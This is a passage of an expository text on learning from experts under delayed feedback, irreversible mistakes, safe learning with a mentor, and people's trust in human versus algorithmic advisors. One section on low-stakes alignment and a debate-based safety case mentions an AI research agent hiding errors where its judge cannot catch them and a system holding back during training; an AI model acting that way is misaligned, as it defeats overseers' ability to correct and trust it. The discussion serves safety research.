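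The learning rate in the single-learner bound depends on D, which the learner seldom knows beforehand. Bistritz, Zhou and colleagues solve this in *No Weighted-Regret Learning in Adversarial Bandits with Delays* (2021) with a second doubling trick. The learner starts a new period when either the number of rounds or the running total of missing outcomes has doubled.

Under bandit feedback, the regret from delay adds to the regret from seeing only one loss per round. Masoudian, Zimmert and Seldin (2022) report in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* that with a fixed delay of d rounds, the best possible regret is of order √(TN) + √(dT ln N). Ignoring constant factors, the second term is larger only if d exceeds N/ln N, which is about 4 rounds for ten experts and 145 for a thousand. With a large pool, bandit feedback already slows learning so much that a short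 delay adds little regret.

### Ignoring very late outcomes

A few extremely late outcomes can greatly weaken a bound that depends on the total delay D. Suppose the outcomes of the first 50 of 1,000 rounds arrive only after the last decision, and all the others arrive immediately. D is then 48,725, and with ten experts the bound rises from 34 without delays to 337.

The learner can simply leave those 50 rounds out of her calculations. Each of them costs her at most 1 point, and the remaining 950 rounds are an ordinary game with a bound of 33, so her regret is at most 83. Ignoring the 100 slow outcomes in the earlier example also helps a little, lowering the bound from 155 to 132. Masoudian and colleagues describe a version of this for bandit feedback, due to Zimmert and Seldin, which needs no advance knowledge of the delays because it goes by the number of outstanding outcomes. Its regret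 is of order √(TN) plus the smallest possible value of

(number of rounds ignored) + √(total delay of the rest × ln N)

They also prove that no rule can achieve a lower order.

Ignoring late outcomes doesn't help if nearly all of them are late. Bistritz and colleagues note that every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to T if the delay in round t grows like t log t. If the delay is t ln t, the learner knows the outcomes of 164 decisions (16 percent) after 1,000 rounds and about 81,000 (8 percent) after a million, and the share keeps shrinking towards zero.

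### Guessing the missing outcomes

The learner can also guess the losses she hasn't seen yet. In *Online Learning with Optimism and Delay*, Flaspohler, Orabona and colleagues (2021) let her add to each expert's known losses a forecast of the d losses still missing and of the one in the coming round. When a real loss arrives, it replaces the guess. More accurate guesses give smaller regret, and even with bad guesses the regret is at worst of order √((d + 1)T), the same as under delay without guessing. One simple guess is that each expert's missing losses all equal its last known loss.

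They tested this on forecasts of temperature and rainfall in the western United States, made three to four weeks and five to six weeks ahead. Six models, some based on physics and others on machine learning, each made 26 forecasts a year from 2011 to 2020. The learner was always waiting for the outcomes of two or three forecasts. Its own forecast was a weighted average of the models' forecasts, and its loss was the root mean square error over 514 locations. Their most successful rule weights each model according to its accumulated lead over the learner, never lets that total fall below zero, and has no learning rate to tune.

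| Task | This rule | Best single model | Worst single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall, 3–4 weeks | 21.675 | 21.973 | 23.344 |
| Rainfall, 5–6 weeks | 21.838 | 21.993 | 23.257 |
| Temperature, 3–4 weeks | 2.247 | 2.253 | 2.508 |
| Temperature, 5–6 weeks | 2.303 | 2.270 | 2.569 |

The rule did better than the best model in three of the four tasks, though never by more than 1.4 percent. That is still impressive, because nobody knew beforehand which model would be best. The worst-case theory can't explain this result, since with six experts, 26 rounds, a delay of 3 and losses between 0 and 1, the bound for separate copies is 9.7 points out of 26. A single learner did better than separate copies in every task. For temperature five to six weeks ahead, for example, its error was 2.303 against 2.315. Several ways of guessing how the missing rounds went did better than not guessing. A second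 learner that chose among them avoided the worst ones but didn't beat simply guessing that those rounds went like the last known one. *SubseasonalClimateUSA* (2021), a larger collection of such forecasts, also reports that combining models by online learning improved accuracy.

Sometimes the learner never sees the correct answer, but a slower and better method can estimate it later. *AAA* (Song, Suehiro and Uchida, 2020) uses Hedge to choose among trackers, programs that follow an object through a video. The learner is never told the object's true position, but occasionally a tracker finds something that looks almost exactly like the object in the first frame. A slower program then works out the most plausible path since the last such match, and Hedge scores every tracker against this path. If no match occurs until the end, the delay is so long that the bound grows in proportion to the length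 of the video.

Song and colleagues write that their guarantee holds even though the reconstructed path isn't always exact. This is correct for regret measured against the reconstructed path, but the true regret can be larger. If each tracker's reconstructed loss is off by up to 0.05 per frame, the true regret can be larger by 0.1 per frame, or 100 points over 1,000 frames.

### Outcomes that come after the decisions

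Suppose a coastal town asks ten advisors every year how high the sea will be in fifty years, then decides how much to spend on its sea wall. The town makes fifty more decisions before it learns the first outcome, and by then a wall that is too low may have failed beyond repair. The town could run 51 copies of Hedge, but it would need about 23,500 years to come within five percentage points of the best advisor.

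Long delays also make it harder to say who was a good forecaster. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, show this with a series of fair coins. Forecasters predict the first coin once, the second ten times, the third 100 times and so on, and they see each coin only after making all their predictions about it. The right forecast is always 50 percent, which loses 0.25 each time under squared error. A gambler who always says "heads" loses 0 or 1 each time. If the first two coins land tails and the third lands heads, the gambler has lost 11 points after 111 predictions and the perfect forecaster has lost 27.75. Whenever the latest coin lands heads, the perfect forecaster's regret is at least 15 percent of the number of rounds, however long the game goes on. If the pool also contains a gambler who always says "tails", no learner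 can make its average regret go to zero.

The 100 predictions about the third coin amount to one prediction made 100 times. Likewise, an advisor to the town whose 100 correct forecasts all depended on the same rise in temperature has about as much of a record as an advisor with one correct forecast. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore compare forecasters only on selected predictions spaced far enough apart to be independent. If one forecaster gives the true probabilities, their algorithm eventually predicts as well as that forecaster, but they call their bounds on how long this takes "very, very weak".

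### Short-run questions and early indicators

The town could judge its advisors on forecasts for next year and follow the best one on forecasts for the next fifty years. Hedge's guarantee then covers only the short-run forecasts, and the town's long-run gain depends on how strongly short-run and long-run skill are correlated. Suppose that both skills follow a bell curve and that long-run competence has a standard deviation of ten percentage points among advisors. If the town could pick the best of ten by long-run competence, it would on average get an advisor 15 points better than a random one. If it picks by short-run competence, it gains less than 5 points when the correlation is 0.3 and nothing when there is no correlation.

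The correlation could also be negative. An advisor who extends last year's trend may be right about next year 90 percent of the time and about the distant future 50 percent of the time. Another who models how ice sheets melt might be right 80 percent of the time about next year and 75 percent about the distant future. With more short-run data, the town would only become more certain that the first advisor is better. For horizons that have already passed, it can check whether the advisors who did best one year ahead also did best, say, ten years ahead. For longer horizons, it has to assume that the pattern continues.

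An early indicator is an intermediate result that helps predict the final one, such as how fast the ice is melting ten years from now. Suppose the indicator is wrong in 20 percent of cases, independently of what the advisors say. An advisor who is right 80 percent of the time will then appear to be right 68 percent of the time, and one who is right 60 percent of the time will appear to be right 56 percent of the time. The better advisor still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, so the town needs about 2.8 times as many forecasts to detect it. The extra forecasts are worthwhile because the town gets an answer forty years earlier.

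The indicator works much less well when an advisor relies on the same signs. An advisor whose forecasts always match the indicator will look right 100 percent of the time but be right 80 percent of the time. A better advisor, who is right 85 percent of the time independently of the indicator, will look right only 71 percent of the time. Treating the indicator as a guess in Flaspohler and colleagues' sense is safer than treating it as an outcome, because the real result eventually replaces it. But this protects the town only if the real result arrives while the town still has decisions to make.

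### Judging advisors by their agreement

We can see how often advisors agree without waiting for feedback, and this tells us something about their competence. Suppose A, B and C answer many yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. An advisor's edge is the share of their answers that are right minus the share that are wrong. For any two advisors, the share of questions on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree equals the product of their edges.

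Say A and B agree on 74 percent of questions, A and C on 66 percent, and B and C on 62 percent. The products of their edges are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. A's edge squared is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so A's edge is 0.8 and A is right 90 percent of the time. The same method gives 80 percent for B and 70 percent for C, without anyone looking up an answer. The only other possibility is that A, B and C are right 10, 20 and 30 percent of the time, which would produce the same agreement rates.

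Baharad, Goldberger and colleagues, in *Beyond Condorcet*, have a method for any number of voters:

1. Estimate each voter's competence by how often they side with the majority.
2. Use these estimates as log-odds weights to calculate how likely each answer is to be right.
3. Estimate each voter's competence again, as the average probability that their answers were right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

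In their example, five voters with competences of 46, 54, 92, 20 and 92 percent answer ten questions. The majority vote gets six right, as does the weighted vote after the first pass. Once the method converges, the weighted vote gets all ten right. The method also gives the fourth voter a negative weight, because it estimates that this voter is usually wrong.

They also simulated large groups whose competences could be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. With 100 questions, the method got 94 percent right and a simple majority about 69 percent. To rule out the mirror-image solution, they assumed only that a unanimous vote is more likely to be right than wrong. Most of the remaining errors came from cases where this assumption held only narrowly and the method chose the mirror image, which made every answer wrong.

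We can learn something about jurors' competence even from a single jury vote. If every juror is known to be right 60 percent of the time, a margin of ten votes makes the verdict 98 percent likely to be right, whether the vote was 10 to 0 or 505 to 495. Romeijn and Atkinson (2011), in *Learning juror competence*, instead learn competence from the vote itself, and the size of the jury then matters too. Suppose, for illustration, that all the jurors have the same competence and that any value between 50 and 100 percent is equally likely beforehand. The majority is then right with a probability of 99.95 percent after a 10 to 0 vote, 84 percent after 55 to 45 and only 62 percent after 505 to 495, because so close a vote in a large jury suggests that the jurors are barely better than chance.

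All of this fails when the majority shares an error. Suppose A, B and C took the same course and always give the same answers, while D and E answer independently. All five answer ten questions.

| Advisor | Wrong on questions | Actually right | Agrees with the majority | Estimated competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 60% | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| D | 1 | 90% | 5 of 10 | 50% |
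| E | 2 | 90% | 5 of 10 | 50% |

Baharad and colleagues' method stops here because the estimates no longer change. It gives the three classmates unlimited weight and the two best advisors none. It treats all ten of its answers as certain, though four are wrong. Their assumption about unanimous votes doesn't help, since all five advisors agree on questions 3 to 6 and are right. More questions of the same kind would only confirm the estimates.

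Long-range advisors are likely to be in this position, because they often learn from the same data and the same models. In the example, the town could discover the problem by checking the answers to a few of the questions where the advisors disagree. On questions 7 to 10, a single verified answer would show that at least one advisor the method rates as infallible can be wrong. If nobody can verify any of these answers before the decision is due, the town has to use what it knows about the sources of its advisors' opinions to judge whether the advisors are independent.

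## What if a mistake cannot be undone?

If a town's sea wall fails in a flood, the town learns too late which advisor was right about its height. Regret bounds are poorly suited to such decisions because they add up losses over many rounds, so later good decisions can offset an early bad one.

### A hundred small questions and a large one

Suppose the roofer asks ten advisors a hundred small questions, such as which sealant to use, and then asks them whether an old roof will bear her crew's weight. Advisor A has been right on all hundred small questions, and the other nine have each been wrong on 20. If she uses Hedge with the learning rate that minimises the bound for 101 rounds, 0.43, A has 99.8 percent of the weight when she asks about the roof. A says the roof will hold, and the other nine say it won't. She sends the crew up, and the roof collapses.

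Hedge's guarantee still holds. A has lost one point in 101 rounds and remains the best expert in hindsight. The roofer's regret is at most 10.8 points, and the collapse adds nothing to it because A was wrong too. The bound limits how many more mistakes she makes than the best expert, but it doesn't limit which mistakes she makes.

The collapse also counted as one point, the same as a wrong sealant. She could instead score the advice by the damage it does. If the collapse is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong sealant, it counts as 1 point and the sealant as 0.001. After the small questions, A then leads by 0.02 points and has 10.1 percent of the weight. She will probably not follow A this time, but only because she has learned almost nothing. Her regret bound is still 10.8 points, which now equals the damage of nearly eleven collapses.

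As in the example of the swindler, she can get a better bound if she knows the stakes beforehand. If the largest possible loss in round t is bₜ, Hoeffding's lemma gives bₜ² in place of 1 in the proof of Hedge's bound, and the best learning rate then leads to

Regret ≤ √(½ ln N × Σₜ bₜ²)

This helps if many rounds share the high stakes. If 100 rounds in 1,000 have a stake of 1 and the others a stake of 0.1, the bound for ten experts is 11.2 instead of 34. But the sum of squared stakes is never smaller than the square of the largest stake, so with eight or more experts the bound is always larger than the largest single loss, however many low-stakes rounds she has played. Small questions prepare her for the large one only if advisors who are good at small questions are also good at large ones, which the regret bound does not require.

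### Decide only if everyone agrees

If one of ten experts is perfect, the halving algorithm makes at most three mistakes, but the collapse may be one of them. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, study learners who must not make any mistakes but may say "I don't know" and then hear the right answer. For a finite pool of experts, their simplest rule is:

1. The learner keeps a list of the experts she has not yet caught in a mistake.
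2. If everyone on the list agrees, she does what they say.
3. If any two disagree, she asks somebody who knows the answer, and then crosses off everyone who was wrong.

The perfect expert always stays on the list, so when everyone on it agrees, they must be right, and she never makes a mistake. Each question removes at least one expert, so with ten experts she asks at most nine questions. She needs no feedback in the rounds when she doesn't ask.

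The drawback is that the cautious rule may need 999 questions with 1,000 experts, while halving makes at most nine mistakes. This happens if each question rules out only one dissenting expert. If the imperfect experts toss coins, each question removes about half of them, and the cautious rule needs only about ten questions.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum show in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that allowing even one mistake lets the learner avoid most of the questions. With 1,000 experts, she follows the majority if fewer than about 32 experts dissent, and asks otherwise. Each question removes at least 32 experts, so she asks at most about 32 questions before her first mistake. After that mistake only the dissenters remain, fewer than 32 of them, and she asks whenever they disagree. The total is at most about 63 questions, or 45 if she adjusts the threshold as the list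 shrinks.

| Mistakes allowed | Questions needed at most (1,000 experts, one perfect) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999 |
| 1 | about 45 |
| 2 | about 30 |
| 3 | about 22 |
| 9 | 0 |

Sometimes a learner can avoid every mistake only by asking an impractical number of questions. Suppose exactly one of a million mushroom species is poisonous, and each of a million experts names a different species. A learner who assumes that every mushroom is safe makes only one mistake, which is eating the poisonous one. To avoid it, she may have to ask about 999,999 species. Sayedi and colleagues use the same structure to show that a problem with a mistake bound of one can require exponentially many questions when no mistakes are allowed.

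The cautious rule also needs a perfect expert in the pool, and the roofer had none. Her hundred small questions would have removed the nine advisors who were right about the roof, leaving only A. With one advisor left there could be no disagreement, so she would have sent the crew up without asking. She could instead keep every expert who has made at most m known mistakes, where m is the number the best expert will make. The best expert then always stays on the list, so she makes a mistake only when that expert does, and with ten experts she asks at most 9(m + 1) + m questions. For m = 1, that is at most 19 questions and one mistake, but in this case the one mistake is the collapse.

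She also needs someone who can answer correctly and in time, such as a structural engineer who can inspect the roof. A single false answer can make her discard the perfect expert. If the answers are random, she needs many of them. Li and colleagues show that learning one unknown probability to within five percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes up to 738 questions. They leave open whether there is a general way to adapt a rule designed for exact answers so that it works with noisy ones.

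### Low stakes and retraining

AI developers can often correct a system by training it further, if it hasn't yet done anything irreversible. In 2021 Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, proposed studying this case separately under the name "low-stakes alignment". A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so only the system's average behaviour over a long time counts. Developers can then keep retraining the system on the decisions it actually faces. When conditions change, it may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before it does much damage.

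The argument resembles a regret bound. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) summarises it using ρ, the largest loss a single decision can cause, and k, the number of rounds before retraining takes effect. The goal is a total result within the order of ρk√T of what a system with the intended goals would have achieved.

If a decision can lose at most 1 point and k is 100, the bound, ignoring constant factors, is 100,000 points over a million decisions, or a tenth of a point per decision. If a single decision could lose 10,000 points, it would take 100 trillion decisions to bring the bound down to a tenth of a point per decision.

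Christiano defines the loss from a decision to include all its later consequences, assuming that the system behaves as intended afterwards, so it covers lasting damage that ordinary regret leaves out. But somebody has to judge those long-run effects during training, and he concedes that nobody can calculate them exactly. The mathematical guarantee for the usual training method also holds only for convex losses, which neural networks don't have, though he expects a similar result in practice.

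He also doesn't think low stakes make AI safe. Even if safeguards forced every big change to happen in thousands of small steps, a system could still do great harm through steps people didn't understand. Retraining doesn't help if the people judging the decisions can't tell good ones from bad. He wanted to isolate this problem of finding the right training objective.

A critic of Christiano's proposal replied that other assumptions would isolate the problem equally well, such as assuming that the system is really trying to achieve the objective it was given. Christiano answered that it is unclear what this means in a new situation, where several objectives may fit the same training examples. His own assumption is about the world rather than the system, which the critic accepted as an advantage. Another commentator pointed out that the system no longer has to guess what people want in new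 situations, but part of the difficulty shifts to getting the training signal right. The same commentator wondered whether assuming low stakes might favour training methods that raise the stakes in practice. Christiano's position is that a method that creates high stakes has failed, and the assumption doesn't excuse it.

Buhl and colleagues apply the idea to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Two copies of the system debate whether an answer is right, a model of a human judge decides, and the decision is used as the training signal. To keep the stakes low, the agent works in an offline data centre for a limited time, such as 12 hours, before the developers reset it. Retraining continues throughout.

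The argument then has to show that the agent can't do unacceptable damage with the few errors that remain. Buhl and colleagues' main worry is that the agent could place those errors where the judge can't catch them, so that together they do serious harm. They therefore propose holding extra debates about each finished research paper and using the paper only if it passes every one. If a bad paper has a one in ten chance of passing each debate and the debates are independent, five debates let through one bad paper in 100,000. If every debate misses the same bad papers, they let through one in ten.

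They don't think a developer could make a strong case of this kind today, partly because nobody knows how to prove that a system isn't holding back during training. If the stakes are high, the argument also loses its main support, because retraining comes only after the error.

### Surviving every round

Christiano wrote that he could define the low-stakes part of the problem but did not quite know how to formulate catastrophes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, propose a formulation. In each round an agent faces a situation and chooses an action. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of these payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round.

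A small average risk is not enough to keep this product high. Suppose the risk in each of T rounds is 1/√T. Over 100 rounds, the risk is 10 percent a round, and the agent's chance of surviving is about 1 in 38,000. Over 10,000 rounds, the risk is only 1 percent a round, but the chance of surviving is practically zero. The agent almost certainly dies even though its average risk tends to zero as the game gets longer, which would satisfy the usual no-regret standard.

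The agent can ask a mentor, a supervisor who shows what they would do in the current situation. Regret is now the mentor's probability of surviving all T rounds minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want total regret, not just the average per round, to tend to zero as T grows. They also want the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to tend to zero.

The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It can learn only from the mentor's answers, so it needs what Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation, the assumption that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, using the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x changes the payoff by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a fixed number.

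This assumption alone doesn't protect the agent. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor for help shrinks to zero, its worst-case regret tends to 1, the largest possible value. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly doesn't survive, although the mentor certainly would.

To see how their construction works, suppose the situations are numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1, L is 1, and there are two actions. An adversary cuts the range into 10,000 equal sections and tosses a coin for each to decide which action is perfectly safe there. The other action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and on average 1 in 40,000. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. In the other 9,000 it chooses wrongly half the time, or in about 450,000 rounds. Together, these risks reduce its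 probability of surviving to about 1 in 77,000.

### Learning from a mentor

The agent can succeed if the mentor's behaviour isn't arbitrary. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor follows one policy, meaning a fixed rule that gives an action for every situation, and that the agent knows a class of policies that contains it. The class must also be learnable without catastrophes, in either of two senses:

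- It has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when one policy in the class is always right.
- It has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every combination of actions. In this case the adversary may not pick the exact situations, but only a sufficiently spread-out probability distribution for each.

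The agent then runs Hedge with the policies as its experts. In randomly chosen rounds it asks the mentor and updates the weights. In the other rounds it draws a policy and takes the action that policy recommends if the mentor has chosen that action before in a similar enough situation. Otherwise it asks the mentor. Hedge limits the number of rounds in which the agent acts differently from the mentor, and the similarity check limits the risk in each of those rounds. Together they make both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks tend to zero.

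Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the number of questions, though their bound on regret shrinks slightly more slowly as T grows. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the agent asks for help in a share of rounds of order T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table ignores constant factors.

| Numbers that describe a situation | Share of rounds with a question, T = 1 million | Rounds needed to reduce the share to 3% |
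|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | about 1 million |
| 10 | 53% | about 10³³ |

An agent in a realistic setting would therefore need its mentor almost all the time, at least by this bound. Plaut and colleagues say that when n is large, the rates are barely better than asking every time, and that the method isn't ready for practical use. The agent doesn't have to know L, but it must measure exactly how similar two situations are. They compare this requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. The mentor also has to be good, because an agent that copies a mentor with a 50 percent chance of survival will at best have about the same chance.

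### Actions that change the world for good

In this model the agent only has to avoid catastrophe, and its actions don't change the situations it is compared on. The 2025 paper drops both restrictions. Each action affects the next situation, some changes are permanent, nobody resets the agent, and it has to earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe.

Without a mentor, no rule can guarantee success here. Suppose one of two doors leads forever to high rewards, the other forever to low ones, and nothing distinguishes them. As in the back pain example, ordinary regret stays low after the wrong choice, because every action behind the wrong door is equally bad. Like policy regret, Plaut and colleagues' measure therefore compares the agent's rewards with those the mentor would have earned from the same start. If the agent chose the wrong door and the mentor would have chosen the right one, the agent's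 regret is close to T.

Their proof relies on the agent never seeing the payoffs. Its behaviour can't depend on what counts as a catastrophe, so the safety guarantee holds for every definition that satisfies local generalisation. They can therefore define a "catastrophe" as entering any set of situations they like. Since the guarantee holds for each of these sets, the agent ends up in nearly the same situations as the mentor and earns nearly the same rewards. Its regret is at most T + 1 times its regret in the safety model, which tends to zero, so its average regret per round also tends to zero. The agent still asks the mentor in only a vanishing share of rounds. The result requires local generalisation for the way actions change the world, in addition to the earlier assumptions about the mentor's policy.

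*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that needs no measure of similarity and can have several mentors. The agent has only ever received rewards between 0 and 1, but it believes that rewards as low as −L are possible, where L is now a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. Whenever the value it predicts for its best plan falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. A randomly chosen mentor also takes over from time to time. The probability that such a takeover starts in round t is t^(−1/3), which is 10 percent in round 1,000 and 1 percent in round a million.

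In the long run this agent does at least about as well as its best mentor in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that any kind of event a short computer program can recognise will, if it happens, first happen while a mentor is in control. The agent is therefore only as careful as its least careful mentor, since it may later repeat what any of them has done. The proof assumes that the agent's beliefs give some weight to the true description of its environment. The beliefs in their model cover every computable environment, and no computer can calculate them exactly.

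### When there is nobody to ask

A mentor may be too expensive, or may not answer in time. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) instead let the agent choose in each round between abstaining, which always earns 0, and following an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. They assume that the policy does well in the most familiar situation, that its reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between situations, and that the situations come independently from one fixed distribution.

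Many standard methods start by trying every option once, which in this model can lead to infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no rule, however cautious, can make its average regret tend to zero, because the agent can learn whether the policy works only by risking a disaster.

The algorithm abstains in every situation further than ln T from the familiar one. It divides the rest into small cells and follows the policy in each cell until the results show that it does harm there. With T = 1,000,000 rounds and L = 1, the agent can therefore lose at most about 14 points in a single round. It will make harmful mistakes, but it could make up for any one of them over that many rounds.

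For any fixed distribution of situations, the average regret tends to zero, but slowly. Even when a single number describes each situation, the regret bound over a million rounds is about 1.9 million points, ignoring constant factors, while an agent that always abstains would have a regret of at most a million. Liaw and Plaut also note that no mistake in their model is irreparable in every case, since a long enough game can make up for any finite loss. Death or a permanent loss of control would need a different model, like the one with the two doors, where an agent with nobody to ask can only guess.

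## How do people update their trust in human and algorithmic advisors?

Hedge cuts an expert's weight by the same factor for the same loss, whether the expert is a pilot or an AI weather model. People often react differently to the same mistake depending on whether a person or an algorithm made it.

### After seeing an algorithm err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments on this. In the first, 361 people forecast how well real business students had done compared with their classmates, on a scale from 0 to 100. They had a few facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience, and a statistical model made forecasts from the same data. The experiment had three steps:

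1. The researchers divided the participants at random into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true result after each. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, a third saw both, and the fourth skipped the practice.
2. Everyone chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. Each forecast within five points of the truth would earn $1.
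3. They made the ten forecasts.

*Algorithm aversion* is people's tendency, after seeing an algorithm err, to abandon it more readily than they would a human who errs as much. The counts below, from the reanalysis *An example data analysis*, show how strong this tendency was in the data.

| What participants had seen | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| No forecasts | 59 of 91 (65%) |
| Their own forecasts | 57 of 90 (63%) |
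| The model's forecasts | 23 of 90 (26%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) |

The model was far from perfect, but it was more accurate than the participants. In the group that saw both, its average error was 23 points and theirs was 27. Over the ten paid forecasts, using the model would have earned a participant $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for using their own forecasts.

Hedge would have shifted weight toward the model instead. Suppose the model's starting weight is 65 percent, the share of people who chose it untested, and an error of 100 points counts as a loss of 1. Over 15 rounds, the model's total loss is about 0.53 lower than the participant's. With a learning rate of 0.61, which suits two experts and 15 rounds, the model's weight rises from 65 to 72 percent.

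The result also held when people chose between the model and another participant's forecasts, and when they ranked US states by number of airline passengers, where the humans' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, 610 of the 741 people who saw both the model's and the human's records saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments that compared groups, even these people chose the model significantly less often than people who had never seen it perform. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in all four, while seeing the human's larger errors significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one.

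### Before any errors

By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people who had seen no results preferred algorithmic advice to human advice. They measured trust by how far people moved towards the advice. Someone who guesses that a man weighs 140 pounds, hears the advice "163" and changes the guess to 150 has moved 10 of the 23 pounds, so the weight on advice is 10/23, or about 0.43.

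In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received the same advice, 163 pounds. The average weight on advice was 0.45 when people were told the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they were told it came from other people. The label had a similar effect on forecasts of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and of how someone would judge a potential date (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, and on average these researchers expected people to trust the human advice more.

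They then reused Dietvorst and colleagues' airline task without showing participants any results. Given a choice between the algorithm's estimate and another participant's, 88 percent chose the algorithm's. When the alternative was their own estimate, 66 percent did. Logg and colleagues point out that this agrees with the earlier experiments, where people who had seen no forecasts also preferred the model or were indifferent. In this kind of task, people start out trusting an algorithm at least as much as a human and lose that trust when they see the algorithm make errors.

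Professionals may use advice differently from laypeople. In a study by Logg and colleagues, 70 people who worked in US national security gave little weight to advice from either people or algorithms. As a result, they forecast less accurately than laypeople who received the algorithmic advice.

### Which tasks people leave to an algorithm

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI to humans by 0.27 standard deviations (d = 0.27) when they thought it was more capable at the task and saw no need to tailor the decision to the individual. When either condition was not met, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations (d = −0.50). If attitudes follow a bell curve, a random person judging an AI advisor is more favourable than a random person judging a human one 58 percent of the time in the first case and 36 percent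 in the second. The first condition is about how capable people think the AI is, so these results don't show whether the preference was justified.

People express more favourable views of AI advice than their behaviour suggests. In the meta-analysis, the preference for AI was stronger when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises another meta-analysis, which found that people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but rated human and AI advice about equally when they only had to evaluate it. The preference for human advice was weaker when the decision mattered little to them personally.

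Researchers have also tried to reduce algorithm aversion. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments and found that these attempts had an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Changing the setting in which people encountered the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. One promising method is to tell people how many others found the algorithm useful. But that could just as easily raise trust in a bad algorithm, whereas feedback on the algorithm's results can also lower trust.

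### Learning over many rounds

The evidence on repeated feedback is mixed. *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) cites two experiments in which people's reliance on an algorithm fell faster after errors than their reliance on a human did, and six in which reliance on algorithms grew as people saw accurate predictions.

In one experiment, people played rock, paper, scissors for 50 rounds at a time with advice from a learning algorithm. In each round they made a provisional choice, saw the advice, and then kept their choice or switched. The result also showed them what the other choice would have brought, so they had full feedback. Players who had followed the advice reacted to how it turned out, but those who had rejected it tended to reject it again in the next round, whatever the outcome.

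The players also relied on the algorithm less if it made errors early on, and more if it began well. Both patterns depart from Hedge, in which an expert's weight depends only on its total loss. It makes no difference whether the learner followed the advice, or whether the errors came in round 2 or round 40. With full feedback, there is no good reason to learn less from advice one rejected. (Outside the laboratory, people often never find out whether rejected advice was right.)

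*Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five preregistered studies with 1,351 people, who repeatedly chose between lotteries without knowing the odds. Their advisors were human or algorithmic, and sometimes disagreed. Some advice favoured the lottery with the higher average payoff, and some the lottery that paid more in most rounds. Participants learned to prefer the advisor who was better most of the time, even if that advisor's choices were worse on average. This often reversed their initial preference for a human or an algorithm, and depended on how easily they could tell which advisor was better most of the time.

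Suppose one lottery always pays nothing, while another pays 1 point nine times in ten and loses 20 points the tenth time. An advisor who always recommends the second lottery does better in 90 percent of rounds than an advisor who always recommends the first, but loses 1.1 points a round on average. If an advisor's loss is 1 whenever the other advisor did better in that round, Hedge comes to favor the worse advisor, as people do. If the loss is the number of points lost, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, Hedge comes to favor the better one. The participants' error may thus lie in how they scored the advisors rather than in how they learned from the scores. Short records add to the problem, because there is a 35 percent chance that the 20-point loss doesn't occur in the first ten rounds, and until it does, the worse advisor has the better record by either measure.

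### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Psychologists often describe learning from feedback with a rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 to explain conditioning in animals. Applied to an advisor, it works like this. The learner has an estimate v of the probability that the advisor is right. When the outcome comes in, she counts it as 1 if the advisor was right and 0 if not, and changes her estimate by a fraction α of her surprise:

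new v = v + α × (outcome − v)

The fraction α, between 0 and 1, is also called a learning rate, but unlike Hedge's η, it sets how quickly old outcomes lose influence. Each update multiplies the old estimate by 1 − α, so an outcome from k rounds ago counts (1 − α)^k times as much as the latest one. With α = 0.1, an outcome from 20 rounds ago counts 12 percent as much. In Hedge, a loss of a given size reduces the weight by the same factor whether it occurred today or 2,000 rounds ago.

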